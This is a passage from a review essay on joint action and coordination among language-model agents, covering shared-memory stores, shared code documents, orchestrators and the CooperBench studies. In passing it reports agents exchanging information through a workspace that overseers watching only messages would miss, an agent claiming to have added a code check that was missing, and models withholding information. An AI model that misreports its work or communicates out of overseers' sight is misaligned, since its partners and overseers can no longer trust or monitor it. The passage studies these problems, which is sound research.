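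The predators also coped with unfamiliar prey. When ten men controlled the prey with a joystick, larger groups again caught it more often and more quickly. Lone predators sometimes behaved oddly, for instance by staying in one place, but predators in groups rarely did.

The predators divided roles without representing a shared goal or one another's thoughts, which counts against the claim that dividing up a task requires planned coordination. But they had practised with the same partners for a million rounds, while people can divide up a new task almost immediately. The shared reward also gave the predators a common interest, even if none of them represented it.

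The simulation does not show that lions or chimpanzees hunt this way, since an animal could produce the same movements by more complicated thinking. The simulated hunters knew everyone's exact position, spent no energy and could not signal. An episode also counted as a success if the prey left the arena, although a real lion would get no food from prey that escaped.

### The objection from skilled action

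Suppose several people are carrying a piano down steep stairs. They may have agreed who takes which end, but this doesn't determine how far each person should lean when the piano tips. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2021), in *Skilled we-intentionality*, object that accounts like Bratman's don't explain how people fit their movements together in the moment. Vesper and colleagues, who proposed the minimal view, object to theories built on language, intentions and commitments for the same reason.

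Kiverstein and Rietveld argue that people don't need a plan for who does what and when, because they rely on affordances, the possibilities for action that the surroundings offer to someone with the right skills. When people carry a piano on stairs, its weight and the shape of the stairs limit how each person can move, and each person adjusts to the others' effect on the piano.

Kiverstein and Rietveld's main evidence is an experiment in which pairs of people moved wooden planks of different lengths from a conveyor belt. They could touch only the ends of the planks, and decided as each one passed whether to lift it alone or together. When they switched to lifting together depended on the plank's length relative to their combined arm span. A person working alone switched from one hand to two in much the same way. Kiverstein and Rietveld conclude that the two people had temporarily become a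 single system, without reasoning about each other's intentions.

The same result has other explanations. Vesper and colleagues think that each person represented some features of their partner's body and what the two could do together. Knoblich and colleagues treat the experiment as a combination of planned and emergent coordination. When their partner had shorter arms, people with long arms chose to lift together more often than their own reach required, so they were responding to their partner. The experiment doesn't show whether they did this by directly perceiving what the pair could lift or by representing their partner's reach. The experimenters had also told both people the task beforehand.

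Defenders of planning can reply that Bratman's theory is meant to explain how people organise activities over long periods, when they set goals in advance and negotiate who will do what, and not how they balance a piano. Vesper and colleagues accept that theories of this kind suit long-term projects, as well as partners who are separated in space or time and can't see the details of each other's actions.

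Kiverstein and Rietveld respond that skilled responses to the surroundings can explain long projects too. They point to research on artists and architects, including an installation that took five years, and argue that the possibility of making it guided the smaller steps. Their everyday example is someone who is going to cook dinner and finds some ingredients missing, which makes a trip to the supermarket attractive. On this view, there is no need for a separate category of planned coordination.

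This may explain why the cook goes shopping, but it doesn't explain why the cook's partner stays at home. If both noticed the missing vegetables and responded to what they saw, they might both go to the supermarket, or each might leave it to the other. In the example, they avoid this problem because they have already agreed who will cook that night.

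## Language-model agents that share a workspace but exchange no messages

The two cooks could avoid a double trip to the supermarket without speaking. If the one who leaves crosses the vegetables off a list on the fridge, the other can see this and stay at home. Language-model agents often share something like that list, such as a folder, cache or document that each can read and change. Several recent experiments test whether a shared workspace is enough for them to coordinate.

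### Four agents and one store

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of one model a short arithmetic task each and access to a small shared store, where they could save values under names of their choice. At each step, an agent could list the names in the store, read a value, write one or submit its answer. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation that neither could finish alone. Each agent's instructions presented the store as a convenience for its own work and did not mention other agents. The researchers call such a group and its store a "world".

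In one world with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agent 0 had to add up the digits of 861298 to get a number named C_B, and report C_A times C_B. Agent 2 had to add up the digits of 659838 to get C_A, and report the same product. Agents 1 and 3 each had to find the eighth term of a number sequence, which they could do alone. The agents then acted as follows:

1. All four listed the store and found it empty.
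2. Each saved its own result. Agent 0 wrote 34 under C_B, and agent 2 wrote 39 under C_A. Agents 1 and 3 both chose the name "eighth_term", so agent 3's 77 replaced agent 1's 52.
3. Agents 0 and 2 listed the store again and saw each other's entries. Agent 1 read "eighth_term", found 77 and dismissed it as wrong.
4. Agent 0 read C_A, and agent 2 read C_B. Agents 1 and 3 submitted their own answers.
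5. Agents 0 and 2 listed the store once more, and both submitted the right answer, 1326.

The researchers tested nine models, most of them in 50 worlds. With GPT-6 Astra, at least one agent read another's entry in every world, and both partners gave the right answer in 48. At least one agent also read another's entry in all 40 valid worlds with Claude Haiku 4.5, but in only 2 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and in none with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything down. In 100 worlds with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the agents that held half a calculation never saved it. In 501 worlds, a listing showed an agent another agent's entry, and in 493 of those an agent then read an entry that was not its own.

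Follow-up experiments changed one feature of the workspace at a time. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, with 50 worlds in the original system and 50 in an independently built copy.

| Workspace | An agent read another's entry (original / copy) | Both partners were right (original / copy) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with an instruction to check it again | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Shared store, without that instruction | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
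| Private stores, with the instruction | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With private stores, the agents had the same instructions and commands but could see only their own entries. Both systems recorded saved halves in every world, and the agents kept looking for a value that never appeared. The shared store therefore made joint success possible.

The instruction to check again mattered because every agent that needed a partner's value listed the store at its first step, when it was still empty, and the partner usually wrote one step later. In the original system, 99 of 100 such agents listed the store again after their partner had written, but none did when the instruction was removed. Agents without the instruction also wrote less, with saved halves in only 28 of the 50 worlds.

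When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, all four models in that test found and used them. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right in all 50 worlds in both systems, so it could use a partner's result, but it left nothing in the store for a partner to find.

The agents had no joint plan of their own, but the task writers had done some of the coordinating for them. They split the calculation and told both agents the names C_A and C_B, so each knew what to call its half and what to look for. Agents that had to invent their own names might have missed each other's entries.

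### How well the result held up

A second researcher in the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol without seeing the original system. The two sides exchanged digital fingerprints of their files before comparing results, so neither could later change its data unnoticed.

With the original wording, most models behaved much as before, but GPT-5.4 Mini read across agents in 25% of its valid worlds, down from 53%. The researchers could not compare GPT-5.4 because it often replied with several commands at once. The program rejected these replies, which ruled out 49 of its 50 worlds.

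Coordination was weaker with the second researcher's own wording. GPT-6 Astra still read across agents in 41 of 50 worlds, but both partners were right in only 13. The new wording may explain part of this drop, but the models also ran with different reasoning-effort settings. A stricter reply parser also rejected every Claude Haiku 4.5 world, mostly because the model wrote a few words before its command.

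Another weakness is that the original researcher collected most of the data for the main comparison after seeing some of the replication's early figures. This doesn't affect the results in the table, because both sides fixed the design of those experiments before running them.

### Reading is not the same as meaning to coordinate

Agent 0 used agent 2's number, but this doesn't show that agent 2 saved it for another agent. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their halves about as often when the store was private. Without the instruction to check again, they did so in 28 and 23 of 50 worlds with a shared store, and in 27 and 20 with a private one. We would expect similar rates if the agents were keeping notes for themselves. However, they couldn't tell the two kinds of store apart, so the rates don't show what they would have done if they had known about a reader.

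Agents that read a partner's value rarely mentioned a partner either. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the recorded reasoning of 381 such agents and found that 21 referred to another worker, agent or process. None of GPT-6 Astra's 100 agents did. The agents seem to have looked up a value that the task named without considering who had written it.

Agents sometimes read each other's values by accident. In the version with new wording, GPT-5 Nano read other agents' values in 17 worlds, mostly because several agents had saved different things under the same names, such as "calc" and "temp". The two partners were never both right in these worlds, so counting shared reads can overstate coordination.

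Unintended coordination is still a problem for people who oversee such systems. The agents passed information through the shared workspace, which nobody had presented as a communication channel, so a supervisor who watched only for messages would have missed it. The researchers recommend separate stores for agents that are not supposed to share information, and a record of who wrote each entry for agents that are.

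### Repairing a shared schedule

The Tampere agents had to find one particular entry. Rodriguez tested a different use of shared work, in which agents look for the parts of a schedule that most need repair. Their task was to fit 20 to 60 meetings into three to five rooms over five days. The schedule had 20 blocks of two hours each, and each block had a "pressure" score:

pressure = share of empty slots + 2 × double-bookings + ½ × unevenness of room use.

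In every round, agents propose changes to high-pressure blocks. An agent sees its block and the meetings that still need a place, but not the rest of the schedule. A program tries each proposal on a copy of the schedule and applies the best ones that lower the pressure and don't conflict. A block's record of success also fades over time, so that agents return to it. (This fading may not matter much: with it, agents solved 29 of 30 easy problems, and without it 26, a difference that could be chance.)

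Rodriguez compared this method with a conversation and with what Rodriguez called hierarchical control. In the conversation, one agent picked a block and two others discussed how to change it. A team succeeded if, within 50 rounds, it placed every meeting without double-booking anyone.

| Problems | Shared signals | Conversation | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86.7% | 33.3% | 4.4% |
| Medium | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
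| Hard | 15.6% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 48.5% | 11.1% | 1.5% |

The hierarchy was a very weak baseline. It was a single agent, with no manager dividing work among a team. Each round, the agent made one proposal to repair the worst block. If the proposal failed, that block was still the worst, so the agent tried it again. The program rejected 98.7% of its proposals, and in two-thirds of its runs the agent never changed the schedule. Moving on after a failure would have let it work on easier blocks.

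Conversation was a fairer comparison, but it also handled only one block per round, while the shared-signal method handled several at once. The shared-signal method used about four times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Per problem solved, the two methods used similar amounts, 1.27 million tokens for shared signals and 1.45 million for conversation.

All the teams used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the models companies now use as agents. Models this weak may be able to repair a small block but not discuss it usefully. Rodriguez expects stronger models to raise every team's score without changing the teams' order, but did not test this.

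Coordination between agents probably explains little of the shared-signal method's advantage. On easy problems, one agent using the method solved 25 of 30, two solved 28 and four solved 25. A lone agent has nobody to coordinate with, so most of the benefit must come from trying many blocks and keeping only the changes that help. No agent is in charge, but the method relies on a central program to choose among proposals.

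The task suits local repair because Rodriguez defined the scores so that a change in one block never affects the score of another. Every local improvement therefore also improves the whole. If one meeting had to follow another, moving the first could make a block on a different day worse, and an agent that saw only its own block would not know. The proof that these agents eventually settle uses the idea behind potential games and allows such side effects only if they are small.

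### Writing code in a shared document

Parts of a computer program usually depend on one another more than these time blocks do. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) had up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 write small web applications in a shared document. An agent called the outliner wrote a skeleton of the program with gaps marked "TODO". The other agents then watched the document, claimed gaps and filled them in, without sending each other messages.

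To claim a gap, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and checks whether its name is still there. If two agents claim the same gap, the software keeps one name according to a fixed rule, which ends with a comparison of the agents' identification numbers. This breaks the tie in the same way as the robots' serial numbers. (Some larger coding teams use lock files for this purpose.)

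Pugachev ran six tasks 50 times with the agents working at once and 50 times with the work done in sequence.

| Task | In sequence (seconds) | At once (seconds) | Change in time | Change in amount of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 45 | 36 | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56 | 52 | −7% | +10% |
| Text editor | 69 | 64 | −7% | −12% |
| Work timer | 56 | 76 | +36% | +82% |
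| Dashboard | 64 | 83 | +29% | +98% |
| Algorithm display | 66 | 93 | +39% | +189% |

In the best case, using up to five agents cut the time by only about a fifth. In the three slowest tasks, the agents wrote about two to three times as much code. Pugachev points out that they wrote each line faster than before in five of the six tasks, and concludes that the extra code, rather than inefficient coordination, caused the slowdowns.

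But writing too much may itself be a failure of coordination. Agents that don't know what the others will provide might each add their own checks and helper functions. Pugachev suggests that the agents optimised their own parts independently. A quality review gives some support to both readings, as the parallel programs scored 25% higher for code efficiency but 8% lower for general quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the scoring, and no human checked it.

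The software guaranteed that simultaneous edits would merge into the same document for every agent, but not that the result would make sense. Two agents might both define the same thing, or disagree about what kind of data a function should return. Pugachev estimates from an inspection of 60 runs that 5–10% had such conflicts, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures can't all describe the same runs, so the true rate is unclear.

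The outliner's skeleton is a joint plan for dividing the work, even though the agents that carry it out never discuss it. The experiment therefore tests how agents work without messages after planning. It doesn't show whether messages would have helped, because Pugachev compared the team only with the same system working in sequence.

### When copies simply act alike

In each of these experiments, agents in the same group ran the same model or drew on the same small set of models. Copies of one model may make choices that fit together because they work alike, without responding to each other, and this would not be coordination.

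Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much of their agreement comes from this. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter. Some could give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and others had to differ from it. The table shows how often two answers matched.

| Instruction | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
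|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of the same model matched much more often than people did, but they already agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to match. Trying to match raised the rate by only 14 percentage points, to 72%, so a researcher who saw only the higher figure could easily mistake similarity for coordination.

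The models adjusted their answers to some extent. The number 1 made up 6% of their answers when any number would do but 79% when they had to match, apparently because they looked for a focal point. Not every model adjusted. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92% of the time when they could say anything, 92% when they had to match and 93% when they had to differ.

Similarity hurts agents that need to act differently, as the identical robots in the corridor did. If both copies reason that Paris is too obvious and pick the same obscure town, they fail. Ballestero and colleagues found that models did better if they first listed many answers and picked one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also helped them differ but made matching harder.

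Models also don't always find the same options obvious that people do. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked just to pick an answer, models in the main comparison agreed with each other more than people did. When they had to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose options in the middle. Asking them to choose the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to the human level or above.

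Longer reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the lists. An agent that chooses by position can't reliably match a partner that sees a different order. Aharon and colleagues also found that models from the same family agreed more often than mixed groups.

Similarity alone can't explain the right answers in the Tampere experiment, because each partner needed a number that only the other could work out, and no pair succeeded with private stores. But similarity probably made the exchange easier, because both partners had the same habits of saving results and checking the store. It also did some harm, since agents 1 and 3 both chose the name "eighth_term" and one overwrote the other's entry.

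Abrahamsson and colleagues did not test groups of different models. An agent paired with Gemini 3.7 Flash would probably have found no saved results to read, however often it checked. Models that do save their results might label them in ways that other models don't expect, much as signals failed between mixed pairs in Hayler and colleagues' games.

### A game in which similarity hurts

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a task that copies of a model can't solve by acting alike. In the main experiment, ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

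Suppose the target is 203. If all ten agents say 20, the total is 200, and if they all say 21, it is 210. As long as they all say the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach 203. They could succeed if three said 21 and seven said 20, but nobody tells them which three should say 21.

Riedl wanted to know whether the agents' guesses formed a pattern that no single agent could account for. The measure is synergy, which is information that two agents provide together but neither provides alone. For example, if two people each toss a coin, seeing one coin doesn't tell you whether they match, but seeing both does. For each pair of agents, Riedl calculated how much their current guesses reveal about their next ones, and divided this into four parts:

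total information = only from A + only from B + the same from either + synergy.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the rules. In the second, they also had a made-up personality, and in the third, they had a personality and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Synergy appeared under all three conditions, even after comparison with shuffled data. Agents told to think about the others also took on more distinct roles, and their combined guesses gave more information about how far off the group would be next.

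Yet the three kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they found the target. Neither synergy nor the amount of information that agents had in common predicted success by itself, but groups with plenty of both did better. This fits the game, because agents have to pursue the same total while moving by different amounts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) restates these results to support testing for synergy before calling a group more than the sum of its parts. Such a test can show that the agents' behaviour is linked, but not that the links help them perform the task.

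Chance probably helped some groups break the symmetry. In earlier trials with 3 to 15 agents, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about half, and each extra agent lowered the odds by about 8%.

Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Waggle* that agents that all follow the same rule cannot choose one of themselves for a special job unless chance or a difference in their situations breaks the symmetry. This result generalizes the problem of the identical robots in the corridor.

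Zou and colleagues also trained a shared local rule for groups of language-model agents with no roles, manager or group plan. Each agent sees only its own information and short notes from its neighbours. On a test in which 64 agents had to combine their private information, the groups succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with about 15% for simpler methods that used fixed rules or brief exchanges. Because the notes are messages, the result is evidence that agents can coordinate through a shared local rule, but not that a shared workspace alone would have been enough.

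## Language-model agents that talk, plan and divide work

Zou and colleagues' agents passed short notes to their neighbours, and none of them divided the work for the rest. Other teams of language-model agents debate, draw up plans or take instructions from an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work, assigns the parts and combines the results. Researchers usually compare such a team with one agent that does the whole job. This is a hard test for the team, because a single agent has access to everything it has done so far and doesn't need to coordinate with anyone.

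### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, varied the structure of a team while keeping the prompts and tools the same. They ran 260 combinations of structure, model and type of task, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The members of a team shared one limit on reasoning steps, so each had fewer steps than a single agent did. The teams had four structures:

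- independent: each agent works alone, and a program puts the results together without comparing them;
- decentralised: the agents debate in rounds until they agree;
- centralised: an orchestrator gives out the work, then checks and combines the results;
- hybrid: an orchestrator is in charge, but the workers can also message each other.

The study's preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the average scores for each type of task. The changes in the table are relative to a single agent's score, so +81% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

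| Task | One agent's score | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

Decentralised teams gained 75% on financial analysis, 9% on web research and 6% on office tasks, but lost 5% on fixing software and 42% on crafting.

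Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are nearly separate. One agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third considers the effect on operations. Crafting, by contrast, is a short chain of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting needed doing.

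The independent teams show roughly what happens when agents don't coordinate at all. Their agents couldn't see or respond to each other's work, so these teams don't test emergent coordination.

Coordination had a price. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and every kind of team took more:

| Structure | Extra turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 263% | 7.8 |
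| Centralised | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 515% | 5.1 |

Turns also grew faster than team size. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Token use is less clear, because they describe the token budgets as equal but also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent.

The error amplification figures in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The paper describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which makes it sound as if independent teams got 17 times as many answers wrong. Counted by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The paper also uses one figure per team structure for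 every type of task, so the figures can't show for which tasks an orchestrator's checks are worthwhile. It is still plausible that the checks help, because independent teams left out information they needed in 24% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams.

The best-supported finding is that extra agents rarely help when one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues put the threshold at a single-agent score of about 45%. Above that, a team has little to gain and still has the overhead of coordinating. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of 16 new combinations of model and benchmark, though each score came from only 20 tasks and could be off by about 20 percentage points. *TeamBench* (2026) reports the same pattern, that teams help when single agents struggle and hurt when single agents do well. Yubin Kim worked on both studies, so they are not independent.

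The journal version makes more modest claims than the first preprint of December 2025. The preprint covered 180 combinations and four types of task, and its statistical model accounted for 51% of the variation in scores. After Kim and colleagues added software repair and command-line tasks, this fell to 37%, or 41% with a different measure of the language models' ability. A simpler model based only on the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36%, so detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The preprint's claim that teams do especially badly on tasks with many tools also failed a stricter statistical test. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

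### Two programmers and one program

In the financial tasks, agents could work on separate parts and leave an orchestrator to combine them. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks whose parts overlap. In each of its 652 tasks, which are based on 12 open-source libraries, two agents must add different features to the same program. In one task, one agent has to support editable images in the code that prepares data for storage, and the other has to add backups to the same code.

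The researchers showed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution for each set. But in 77% of the tasks, their separate solutions for the two features conflict. Each agent knows only its own feature and works in its own copy of the codebase. The agents can message each other at any time but can't see each other's code. At the end, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

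Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that had to write both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each additional agent added a feature that also had to pass its tests, some of that fall would happen even without coordination problems. If each feature had the same independent chance of passing, 69% with two agents would become 57% with three and 47% with four.

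In the October 2026 conference version, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same restrictions, while agents solved three. Splitting the work therefore doesn't make these tasks too hard. Even on tasks where each agent could write its own feature when working alone, the best models failed about half the time.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. In four of the five models tested, messaging clearly reduced merge conflicts, which arise when two agents edit the same lines differently. But pairs that could send messages succeeded no more often, within the margin of error, than pairs that couldn't.

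Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they write. Messages helped agents coordinate where to edit. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the pair had a merge conflict 29% of the time, and 52% otherwise. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more file names and line numbers, while pairs with conflicts asked more questions, probably because they were already having problems. But one pair agreed exactly which lines each would edit and never discussed what values their code should use. Their changes merged cleanly, but the program still failed. Kate and Dan, the cooks in Grosz and Kraus's example, would have the same problem if they arranged not to need the same pan but each started a different dessert.

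### Broken promises

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed attempts and assigned each to one of three causes.

In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In one case, agent A said it would call a function that agent B was writing, and B said where it would put that function. A then wrote its part without accounting for B's code, and the merge failed.

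In 32% of cases, an agent broke a commitment. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had. Its partner relied on this, but the check was missing from the merged program. In the remaining 26%, agents failed to communicate. For example, one agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a clear warning that had no effect. Agent A told agent B that their two versions would conflict if B added a certain header and A's code to B's copy. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's code, and did.

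These agents' messages arrived reliably, unlike the generals' in the coordinated attack, but the receiver couldn't check them because each agent worked in a separate copy of the code. Tambe's helicopter pilots were programmed to tell their team when they gave up on a goal. No comparable mechanism makes a language model keep a promise it has written or report that it hasn't. Khatua and colleagues suggest replacing promises with things a partner can check, such as the exact changes to the code.

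*When Plans Collide*, presented at ICML 2026, investigates where joint planning fails. Two agents negotiate over several rounds about how to divide shared resources between their private projects. The researchers can calculate the best joint plans, which are Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither agent could do better without the other doing worse. A single agent finds the best solution, but pairs consistently miss it.

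The paper draws on Bratman's theory to divide joint planning into three stages, and pairs of agents failed at all three. In the first, agents should find out what their partner needs, but they disclosed too little. In the second, they should settle on a shared plan, but they stuck close to early proposals that one agent had made without knowing the other's needs, or never really planned together. In the third, each should carry out its part, but agents abandoned plans they had verbally agreed to. Better negotiation would not be enough, because a pair can reach a good agreement and still not act on it.

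More capable models don't necessarily make better partners. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that models that could solve a problem alone did worse when they had to collaborate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, groups of agents were told to maximise their joint revenue and could help each other at no cost. Groups using OpenAI's o3 earned 17% of the best possible result, while groups using the weaker o3-mini earned 50%. Automating one side of the communication helped separate agents that couldn't cooperate from agents that could but didn't. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Explicit communication rules roughly doubled the results of models that couldn't cooperate, while small rewards for sharing helped those that could but didn't.

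### A lead agent and a task list

The pairs in the first CooperBench experiments had no leader and couldn't share code while they worked. In May, CooperBench (2026) published results for newer agents that used GPT-5.5 and could share code. In one arrangement, the two agents shared code through Git, a standard tool for tracking and merging changes. In another, one agent led the other, and they had a shared task list and a scratchpad for passing work to each other.

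| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead, member and shared tools | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| The same, without a formal protocol | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

All the scores are far above the 25% of the 2025 models, but the pairs also had better tools, so newer models explain only part of the improvement. The team with a lead did slightly better than one agent and took longer, although the agents worked at the same time. (The single agent's time is probably a little too high, because its computers were busier.)

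In tests on about 50 tasks, the full team passed 62%, compared with 42% without the task list and 33% without the scratchpad. Dropping the formal protocol did no harm and saved time, because the lead had been spending turns getting the member to mark items as done.

Most of the benefit probably comes from having one agent put the code together. After the member finished, the lead typically worked for another two minutes and twelve seconds, fitting the member's feature into its own version and running the tests again. This is much the same job as a single agent does when it has to make both features work in one program. Without a lead, the two agents ended up with identical code in 32% of cases, because each had copied the other's changes and one of the features had been lost. The lead prevented this but also became a single point of failure. In 87% of the team's failures, the combined program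 was too broken for any tests to run.

CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) then had agents work one after another, with the second starting from the first's finished code. This avoided merging, but the second agent often broke the first one's feature while adding its own. *CooperAgents* therefore had each agent leave a small test of its feature, as a commitment that a partner could check, and required every later agent to keep that test passing.

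On 14 tasks with heavily overlapping features, the results were:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One after another, with tests | 8 |
| One after another | 5 |
| One agent | 5 |
| At the same time, with tests | 3 |
| At the same time | 2 |

In all three of the extra successes, the second agent no longer broke the first one's feature. On each of two other sets of tasks, agents passed one fewer task with the tests. Across all 38 tasks, agents that worked in turn passed 19 without the tests and 20 with them, so the tests help with one kind of failure but may not help overall.

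The comparison between working in turn and working at the same time is clearer. Across 28 pairs of features, the researchers found seven cases in which agents working at the same time broke a feature that a single agent had got right. They found none when agents worked in turn. A planner had tried to divide the work into parts that would not conflict, but the plan failed because the lines each agent would need to change became clear only once the agents had written the code. In this setting, agents did better by responding to existing code than by following a joint plan made in advance.

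### Claiming work without an orchestrator

Working in turn avoids collisions but gives up the time that a team could save. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, tried to keep agents working at the same time with neither an orchestrator nor long waits. In their system, DeLM, the agents share a queue of tasks and a record of findings:

1. The first agent to start chooses a part of the work for itself and lists other parts in the queue.
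2. Each of the others claims a part. The first claim wins, and everyone can see who has claimed what.
3. As soon as an agent has something useful, it adds a short entry to the shared record. An entry can report a fact, a failed approach or a finished part, and can have files attached.
4. Other agents copy the files they need into their own version. If one finds a mistake, it adds a new entry instead of changing the old one.
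5. Each agent builds and submits its own complete solution.

No agent in DeLM is in charge, but the agents share a lot of information, and the first agent's list is a rough joint plan that any of them can extend. They are therefore closer to a team that plans by agreement than to Rodriguez's agents, which saw only the block they were repairing.

In one run, four agents were designing an optical device when agents 1 and 3 independently began adjusting the same five measurements. Agent 1 then saw agent 3's claim, stopped its own search and went back to improving the material. An orchestrator would have noticed the overlap only when both agents reported their results.

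Mao and colleagues compared DeLM with a single coding agent and with the same agent acting as an orchestrator that could create helpers. The table shows averages for ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents use a computer's command line.

| Team | GPT-6 Astra: success, time, cost | Claude Opus 5.5: success, time, cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72%, 27 min, $9.01 | 82%, 131 min, $20.31 |
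| Orchestrator and helpers | 72%, 20 min, $25.80 | 80%, 139 min, $30.88 |
| DeLM, two agents | 85%, 17 min, $13.65 | 93%, 65 min, $17.91 |
| DeLM, four agents | 82%, 13 min, $23.90 | 89%, 53 min, $29.98 |

With both models, two DeLM agents were faster and more accurate than a single agent, and with Claude Opus 5.5 they also cost less. Four agents were faster still but slightly less accurate, because each solution contained more code from other agents and one agent's mistake could spread to several solutions. Mao and colleagues also report a lower cost per submission, since every agent submits a solution, but someone who needs only one solution still pays for all the agents.

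The orchestrators were expensive because helpers repeated each other's investigations, and the orchestrator then added more rounds of testing and review. On one task, Claude's orchestrator spent 73% of its time waiting for helpers. On ten software tasks from a second benchmark, DeepSWE, Claude's success rate fell from 72% alone to 50% with helpers, while two DeLM agents reached 88%. Some of the orchestrator's failures occurred because the software shuts down unfinished helpers once the main agent has waited ten minutes. That setting is easy to change, so these failures are weak evidence about orchestrators in general.

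DeLM also helped a much cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Two agents using that model solved 88% of the DeepSWE tasks, up from 77% for one. This matched a single GPT-6 Astra agent and cost $0.33 per task instead of $9.40, though it took about six minutes longer.

These results come from ten tasks per benchmark, with three runs of each. Success rates varied by as much as 13 percentage points between runs, which is as large as some of the gains. Mao and colleagues chose tasks that took a single GPT-6 Astra agent at least 10 or 15 minutes, since an agent may finish a short task before its partners can help.

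They then removed one feature at a time from the two-agent team. Two agents were only about as fast as one after any one of these changes: removing early sharing of results, removing information about who was doing what, or replacing the shared record with direct messages. No single change lowered accuracy by more than about three percentage points, although the full system had gained 12 to 13 points over one agent. The features may partly replace one another, or some of the gain may come from having two agents try the task. The shared record clearly saves time, but the evidence that it makes agents more accurate is weaker.

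DeLM's gains don't fit Kim and colleagues' 45% rule, because the single agents already solved 72% to 88% of these tasks. The two studies gave teams different conditions. Kim and colleagues' teams had to share a fixed number of steps, while DeLM's agents could together use more than a single agent. DeLM's tasks also took many minutes, which left time to use a partner's findings. The rule may therefore describe short tasks on a fixed budget better than long ones on which a team can spend more. (Cursor, a company that makes coding software, has run far larger teams of planners and workers.)

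### A coordinator that tells agents when to wait

DeLM is designed to avoid waiting, but some tasks require it. In Overcooked, a cook can't serve soup until it is ready, and two cooks can block each other in a narrow kitchen. The cooks also have no time for a long discussion before each move. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such tasks in which a language model acts as the coordinator and writes a list of actions for every agent in a single call.

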